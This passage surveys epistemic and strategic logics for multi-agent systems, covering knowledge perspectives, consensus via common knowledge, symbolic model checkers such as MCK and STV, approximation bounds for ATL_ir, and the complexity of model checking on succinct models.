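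Before risking the hint, player a must also know that b will draw the right conclusion (written K_a○K_b p). This requires a to know that b knows a's strategy.

| Sequences in I | After the hint, does b know that she has a 1? | Before the hint, does "a knows that b will know" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| ba | yes | no |
| ba and aba | yes | yes |
| aba | no | yes |

In the last row, a is certain that b knows the strategy, but b does not know it. Then K_a○K_b p is true although ○K_b p is false, so K_a no longer expresses knowledge in the usual sense. Sierra Miranda and Studer call a perspective truthful if it rules out such cases, meaning that if I contains aba, it also contains ba, and likewise for all longer sequences.

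In a truthful perspective, whatever an agent knows is true as long as the agent considers at least one state possible. This condition can fail when a history conflicts with a strategy the agent is relying on. If b knows that a's strategy is to choose left, and then sees a choose right, no state fits everything b has been told and has seen. K_bφ is then true for every φ, including contradictions.

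### Not knowing that one does not know

In standard epistemic logic, an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not know φ. This law, negative introspection, fails for information perspectives. In the switch example with I empty, agent b does not know a's strategy, so K_b○green is false. But a state that b considers possible must contain at least the information b has, and may contain more. The perspective that contains ba is therefore allowed, and K_b○green is true under it. Agent b thus considers it possible that it knows which lamp will light, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

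It is strange for b to be unsure whether anyone has told it a's strategy. This happens because the condition on I′ is one-sided. A stricter condition, requiring b to have exactly the same information in every state it considers possible, would remove this uncertainty and make negative introspection hold.

Sierra Miranda and Studer recover the law differently, by assuming that all strategies are common knowledge among the agents. The set I then contains every possible sequence, so no agent can imagine being better informed, and the same perspective occurs in all the states that an agent considers possible.

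### Agreeing on a value

Their last example is a consensus task. Two agents, a and b, have the inputs 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. They have exchanged inputs over a reliable channel, so both inputs are common knowledge. Agent a then chooses either the minimum or the maximum, without announcing which. Sierra Miranda and Studer count the agents as having agreed if the value is common knowledge between them.

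Suppose a's strategy is to take the minimum. They prove that the decision for 0 is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is common knowledge, which means that I contains ba, aba, baba and so on indefinitely.

If ba is missing from I, b considers it possible that a took the maximum. If I contains ba but not aba, b knows the decision, but a does not know that b knows, because a considers it possible that b is uninformed. Each missing sequence likewise breaks the chain of "a knows that b knows that …" at some point. If no sequence is missing, none is missing from any perspective that either agent considers possible, so no chain of such possibilities, however long, reaches a state in which a took the maximum.

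The theorem concerns one model, in which b cannot observe the decision. Sierra Miranda and Studer describe it as showing that common knowledge of strategies is necessary to solve the consensus problem. But if b could see which value a chose, and both knew from the model that b could see it, the decision would be common knowledge regardless of what b knew about a's strategy. The usual definition of consensus in distributed computing is also weaker, since it requires only that the agents decide on the same value.

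### What an algorithm can check

Without common knowledge operators, model checking is decidable. A formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on the sequences in I with at most k + 2 agents. If it has m nested ○ operators, an algorithm need only consider histories at most m steps longer than the current one. The formula K_a○K_b p has two nested knowledge operators, so sequences of up to four agents may matter. With two agents, there are six such sequences and 2⁶ = 64 perspectives. With three agents, as in Hanabi, there are 42 sequences and about 4.4 trillion perspectives, so trying them all would be impractical even for this short formula.

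The proof does not work for formulas with common knowledge, because their truth can depend on infinitely many sequences, as in the consensus task. Sierra Miranda and Studer suggest limiting perspectives to a finite set of sequences and a list of agents whose strategies are common knowledge, but they do not prove that this would make the problem decidable. They also leave open whether the proof works if agents may consider only truthful perspectives.

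The other open problems are to add "until" and variables for strategies. Without such variables, the logic can express that agent a knows agent b will understand a hint, but not that a has a strategy b would understand. In a later version of the paper, Sierra Miranda and Studer mention first steps towards an extension to Strategy Logic, which Studer and J. Luo are preparing.

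## Model checkers and compactly described systems, 2014–2026

The complexity bounds for ATL_ir and ESL are for explicit models, but most tools take succinct ones as input, in which n yes-or-no variables can represent 2ⁿ states. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states may therefore be exponential in the length of the description. He and colleagues recall a 2006 result by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge that model checking ATL, even with perfect information, takes exponential time in the worst case if systems are written in a language like that of the model checker Mocha.

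The number of strategies grows even faster than the number of states. An agent that sees k of the variables can have 2ᵏ different observations, and a uniform memoryless strategy is a table with one row per observation. With two actions and k = 5, the table has 32 rows and can be filled in about 4.3 billion ways. With k = 10, it has 1,024 rows, and the number of strategies has 309 digits.

Symbolic model checkers store sets of states as Boolean functions instead of listing each state, usually using binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a decision tree that tests the variables in a fixed order, with identical subtrees merged and tests that don't affect the result removed. In a system with 20 Boolean variables, the first variable is true in 524,288 states, but the diagram for that set contains a single test. To find the reachable states, the tool starts with the diagram for the initial states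 and keeps adding successors until the diagram stops changing. This works well if the diagrams stay small, but some functions have huge diagrams whatever the order of the variables.

### What the tools check

| Tool | Properties | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Mocha (1998) | ATL | Perfect information |
| MCMAS | ATL with knowledge operators | Mainly perfect information |
| MCMAS-SLK (2014) | SLK | Uniform, memoryless |
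| MCK (2004) | Temporal epistemic logic; since 2014, also ESL with CTL operators | Uniform, memoryless, deterministic |
| STV (2019) | ATL_ir | Uniform, memoryless |

All of these read compact descriptions, but STV builds the list of global states before checking anything. MCK also has an extension that searches for implementations of knowledge-based programs. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* applies it to the muddy children puzzle and to electing a leader in a network.

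Accounts of MCMAS disagree about whether it requires strategies to be uniform. Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *Symbolic Model Checking Epistemic Strategy Logic*, wrote that it followed ATEL's original semantics and ignored uniformity. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025), in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, still describe it as focusing on perfect information, whereas He and colleagues list it as a tool for ATL_ir. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) offers a likely explanation, which is that MCMAS included early attempts to handle uniform strategies, but they were never central to it. Users can test such a tool on the two-press door. If it reports that a memoryless agent can open the door from state a, it is ignoring uniformity.

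### Strategies as extra variables

Before 2014, symbolic methods for uniform strategies were only partly symbolic. They went through the strategies one at a time, restricting the model to each and checking it with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Huang and van der Meyden's algorithm encodes the strategies in the BDDs too.

It introduces one Boolean variable for each combination of agent, observation and bit needed to encode an action. On the circular track, robot 1 has the variables x_red and x_blue, each true if it pushes on that colour, and robot 2 has x_rough and x_smooth. A further formula connects the variables to what the robots do, for example by requiring that robot 1 pushes on a red floor exactly when x_red is true. The four variables never change during a run. Together they represent all sixteen pairs of strategies, and one diagram can describe many pairs at once. If the carriage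 starts at position 0, it stays there for the first step exactly when x_red and x_rough have the same value, a short condition that covers eight of the sixteen pairs.

The rest is ordinary symbolic model checking on states that include these extra variables, much like the strategy space of ESL. A knowledge operator becomes a universal quantifier over the states that have the same values for the relevant variables. Each ESL variable x stands for a complete global state, so it needs its own copy of all the state and strategy variables.

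Huang and van der Meyden implemented the algorithm in MCK and tested it on trains that share a tunnel. A train can request entry, enter, leave or do nothing, and it sees only its own position and whether its entry light is green. The controller sees the requests and its own record of whether the tunnel is occupied. In the first problem, the trains need a joint strategy that meets three conditions: two trains are never in the tunnel together, a waiting train with a green light eventually enters, and no train stays in the tunnel forever. In the second, the trains follow a fixed strategy and the controller needs a strategy. The running times are from 2014, on a desktop processor with 500 MB of memory per process.

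| Who needs a strategy | Trains | Strategy variables | Strategies | Fully symbolic | Partly symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 2 | 24 | 17 million | 1.1 s | No result in 36 hours |
| Trains | 3 | 36 | 69 billion | 35.9 s | – |
| Trains | 4 | 48 | 281 trillion | 813 s | – |
| Controller | 2 | 7 | 128 | 1.4 s | 5.7 s |
| Controller | 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 2.2 s | 852 s |
| Controller | 4 | 26 | 67 million | 13,237 s | No result in 36 hours |

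The partly symbolic method needed about 0.05 seconds for each of the controller's strategies. At that rate, checking the 17 million strategies of two trains would take more than a week. The fully symbolic method's running time isn't proportional to the number of strategies. It took sixteen times as long on the controller's 67 million strategies as on the trains' 281 trillion, probably because the controller's diagrams were larger.

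However, the method needs a separate strategy variable for every observation. Each additional train gives the controller one more signal to watch, which roughly doubles the number of observations, so the number of strategy variables increases from 7 to 14 to 26. A controller that watched 20 signals could need about a million variables.

In one surprising strategy it found for two trains, the controller sometimes gives one a green light while the other is still in the tunnel. This is safe because the trains' fixed strategy makes them leave after one step, so the tunnel is empty by the time the second train enters. The specification is weaker than it looks, because none of its three conditions requires a train to get through. A controller that never lets any train in would also satisfy all three.

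### Two bounds instead of an exact answer

Another way to check an ATL_ir formula φ is to construct and check two easier formulas, a stronger one, L, that implies φ and a weaker one, U, that φ implies. Then φ is true if L is true and false if U is false. If L is false and U is true, the method is inconclusive.

Dropping the uniformity requirement gives the weaker formula, because a group that can't reach its goal with perfect information can't reach it with less. The stronger formula is harder to find. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested the obvious candidate, the step-by-step algorithm for ATL with a one-step ability operator that respects uniformity. The algorithm was much faster than checking ATL_ir, but its answers showed no correlation with the correct ones.

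Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues (2019) explain in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* how the algorithm goes wrong. Suppose the goal already holds in the actual state, but the agent cannot distinguish that state from one where the goal is unreachable. The algorithm counts the actual state as a success, although the agent has no strategy that it knows will work. Starting only from states where the agent knows that the goal holds gives a correct lower bound for a single agent, but not for a team. This is because the algorithm builds the joint strategy piece by piece, and two pieces may require a member to act differently on the same observation.

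Their solution is to add states in blocks. A block contains all the states connected by the chains that define common knowledge in the group. No member ever has the same observation in two different blocks, so strategies for different blocks cannot conflict. To find where group G can reach φ, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the states where everyone in G knows φ.
2. Add a block if G has one uniform strategy that, from every state in the block, leads to the set built so far without first leaving the block.
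3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The runs may take different numbers of steps to leave the block, which helps when an agent does not notice that time has passed. A standard one-step operator would miss more strategies because it would require success from all the states at the same moment.

The doors from earlier sections show when the bounds settle a question. If the code is displayed, each state is its own block, one press opens the door, and the lower bound is true. If the keypad is dead, nobody can open the door, and the upper bound is false. But at the two-press door, states a and b form one block, and neither "always 0" nor "always 1" works from both, so the lower bound is false. The upper bound is true, because an agent that saw the state could press the right button each time. The bounds therefore leave this case undecided, although the correct answer is no.

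As in the example, the bounds disagree whenever a group fails only because it lacks information. This is because the upper bound is false only if, in some state that a member of the group considers possible, the group would fail even with perfect information. An intruder who cannot open a lock without the code fails only for lack of information, which limits what the method can do for security.

It can also miss abilities that agents do have. Jamroga and colleagues prove that when the lower bound is true, the group has a successful strategy and will still know that it is successful at every stage of carrying it out. The married man in the pub has no such strategy, because on the way home he will doubt that his wife is still there. They use the same theorem to show that the few benchmarks then available were unsuitable for their method, so they tested it on others.

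One test was a small model of voting under coercion. A voter chooses between two candidates and then shows a receipt or refuses to, and a coercer then decides whether to punish the voter. Without a receipt, the coercer cannot tell who received the vote. But punishing any voter who doesn't show the right receipt is a uniform strategy, and it guarantees that the voter either votes as instructed or is punished. The other tests were two versions of card play in bridge. A better data structure for the blocks made the algorithm much faster.

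Later papers report that the bounds often agree. Kurpiewski and colleagues report that the 2019 method was conclusive on many of its benchmark instances and has also worked on models of real voting procedures. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), which applies the same idea to logics with more than two truth values, the two bounds matched in every experiment. The bounds are certain to disagree for some kinds of question, so these results depend as much on the properties tested as on the method.

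Belardinelli and colleagues' three-valued method for perfect recall approximates the model instead of the formula. When the simplified model leaves a property undefined, a refinement procedure adds detail to the model and checks the property again.

### One voter's view of an election

The 2019 algorithm still works on the full list of global states. Kurpiewski and colleagues noticed that this is often unnecessary for a single agent. The algorithm mostly adds or removes whole blocks, and for one agent a block is a local state, so the algorithm can run on a much smaller model of only the agent's local states. This local model has a transition from l to l′ if the agent's event can take it from l to l′, possibly after actions by other agents that the agent does not see. The model also records whether the other agents could keep acting forever without involving the agent.

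The method was tested on elections with one coercer, two candidates and a varying number of voters. The property checked was that voter 1 can vote for candidate 1 without handing over a receipt. Both methods used the STV tool on a 2025 desktop computer with 64 GB of memory, with a two-hour limit per task. The table gives times in seconds, using the faster of two ways to build the local model.

| Voters | Build global model | Check it | Build local model | Check it |
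|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | < 0.01 | 6.5 | < 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 6.6 | < 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 30 | 6.9 | < 0.01 |
| 5 | 36 | 2,659 | 8.7 | < 0.01 |
| 6 | 1,206 | over 2 hours | 29 | < 0.01 |
| 7 | over 2 hours | – | 281 | < 0.01 |
| 8 | over 2 hours | – | 4,046 | < 0.01 |

Checking takes almost no time because voter 1's local model is the same size however many others vote. Building that model is harder, because the tool must determine what the rest of the system can do between the voter's own events. UPPAAL, an existing model checker, did this through a series of reachability queries. The slow part was confirming that the other agents could not keep acting forever without voter 1, which can require exploring a large part of the global model.

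The results are better still if voters may change their votes. The global method failed to check the property for three voters within the limit, whereas building the local model took about 19 seconds for two to nine voters and less than a minute for fifty. This speed depends on the researchers' own observation that voters interact only with the coercer, so the order in which different voters act doesn't affect their local models.

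The property was easy, since the voter only has to cast the vote and keep the receipt. The method handles only one agent at a time, and only goals that the agent can observe. It also gives only a lower bound, so a negative result would have been inconclusive.

### The worst case for compact descriptions

These experiments don't show how hard the problem is in general, a question He and colleagues answered in October 2026 for systems described by Boolean formulas. In their succinct systems, each agent sees its private variables and some of the environment's, and formulas specify the initial states, the legal actions and the transitions. One can translate the input languages of MCMAS and MCK into this form.

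| Logic | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| SLK and SLK_p | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |
| ATL\*_ir | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL_ir | Δ2P-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| One step only, subjective ability | between NP and Δ2P | P^NEXP-complete |
| One step only, objective ability | in P | PSPACE-complete |

The hardness results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for ATL_ir on explicit models only if P and NP differ, but on succinct models they do so unconditionally, because some problems in P^NEXP provably take exponential time. Symbolic methods can therefore succeed only by exploiting regularity in the systems they are given, such as voters who never interact.

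The upper bound for SLK comes from writing out the full model, which takes exponential time, and then playing the game from the first section, in which two players take turns writing out strategies. The model grows exponentially but the formula doesn't, so the number of turns stays small.

### Strategies as Boolean functions

The lower bound for SLK rests on the fact that a table of actions can represent any Boolean function. The starting point is a known AEXP(poly)-complete problem, deciding whether formulas such as these are true:

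- ∃f ∀y₁ ∀y₂ (f(y₁) ≠ y₁)
- ∃f ∀y₁ ∀y₂ (f(y₁) ≠ y₂)

Here f is a function that takes a truth value and returns one. The first formula is true because f can be negation. The second is false because f does not take y₂ as an input, so its value cannot depend on y₂. In general, a formula may begin with a long series of "there is" and "for all" quantifiers over functions, and each function is applied to the same list of variables wherever it appears.

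He and colleagues turn such a formula into a system with an agent for every function and every variable. In the first step, the agents for y₁ and y₂ each announce "true" or "false". In the second, the agent F for the function f sees only the announcement of y₁ and answers "true" or "false". The proposition sat then holds if these values satisfy the condition in brackets. With ∃ and ∀ for strategy quantifiers, the corresponding SLK formula is

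∃x ∀y ∀z (F, x)(Y₁, y)(Y₂, z) ○○sat.

F's strategy must give the same answer whenever F sees the same announcement, so it depends only on y₁. This requirement, uniformity, replaces an explicit list of the function's arguments. A strategy that depends on ten variables is a table with 1,024 rows, but the system description only has to name the ten variables that the agent sees.

The SLK formula contains no knowledge operators and no "until", so leaving these out of the logic would not make model checking easier in the worst case.

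### Correcting the class for ATL_ir

In 2015, Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su classified succinct model checking for ATL_ir and ATL\*_ir as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues later found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The upper-bound argument used an exponential-time computation that alternates polynomially many times between "there is" and "for all". This establishes membership in AEXP(poly) but not in NEXP, which allows only "there is". The lower-bound argument used a formula about objective ability in a single step. Checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete, so the proof would have placed NEXP inside PSPACE.

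NEXP is the right class for deciding whether a group has a strategy, but ATL_ir formulas can also say that a group has no strategy, and can nest one ability operator inside another. Jamroga and Dix's first classification for explicit models was also wrong because it didn't account for negation. The corrected classes for compactly described systems have the same form as those for explicit models, with an NEXP oracle in place of an NP oracle.

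To prove that ATL_ir is this hard, He and colleagues adapt Jamroga and Dix's series of dependent puzzles. They start with a formula that has free variables x₁ to x_w and function quantifiers. The problem is to find the last digit of the satisfying assignment that is largest when read as a binary number. The first digit is 1 if any satisfying assignment starts with 1. Each later digit depends on the ones before it, and finding each digit means deciding whether suitable functions exist.

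In the corresponding game, a coalition claims values for the earlier digits and provides functions to show that the current digit is 1. A challenger either tests the functions or disputes an earlier digit. If the coalition claimed that the disputed digit is 1, it must win the game for that digit. If it claimed 0, it must be unable to win that game, which the formula tests in the same way as Jamroga and Dix's formula does.

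For the upper bound, the algorithm writes out the model and then proceeds much as it does for explicit models. For each ability operator, it makes one NP query per state, all in parallel. The number of queries is therefore exponential, but there are only as many rounds as the formula has ability operators. He and colleagues show that this puts the problem in P^NEXP.

The same procedure handles ATL\*_ir. An LTL goal requires an automaton that may be exponentially larger than the goal, but the written-out model may already be exponentially larger than its description, so the automaton does not push the problem into a higher complexity class. He and colleagues suggest that the complexity gap between the two logics for explicit models may help explain why MCMAS supports ATL_ir and not ATL\*_ir. If the result for succinct models also holds for MCMAS's input language, which they have not established,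 worst-case complexity would not be a reason against adding ATL\*_ir.

### Where subjective ability costs more

Objective and subjective ability lead to the same complexity class for full ATL_ir, but they differ for goals that concern only the next step. With objective ability, any legal joint action in the actual state is part of some uniform strategy, so uniformity imposes no restriction and the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is with perfect information.

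Subjective ability also requires the joint strategy to work in every other state that a member of the coalition considers possible. In a succinctly described system, exponentially many states can look the same to one member while another member can tell many of them apart. In the construction of He and colleagues, some members cannot see the values of y₁ to yₙ, so they consider every combination possible. Each member who represents a function sees that function's arguments. To succeed in one step from all these states, the coalition needs an answer for every combination of arguments, so it must again choose complete Boolean functions. Checking one step of subjective ability is therefore as hard as checking the whole of ATL\*_ir.
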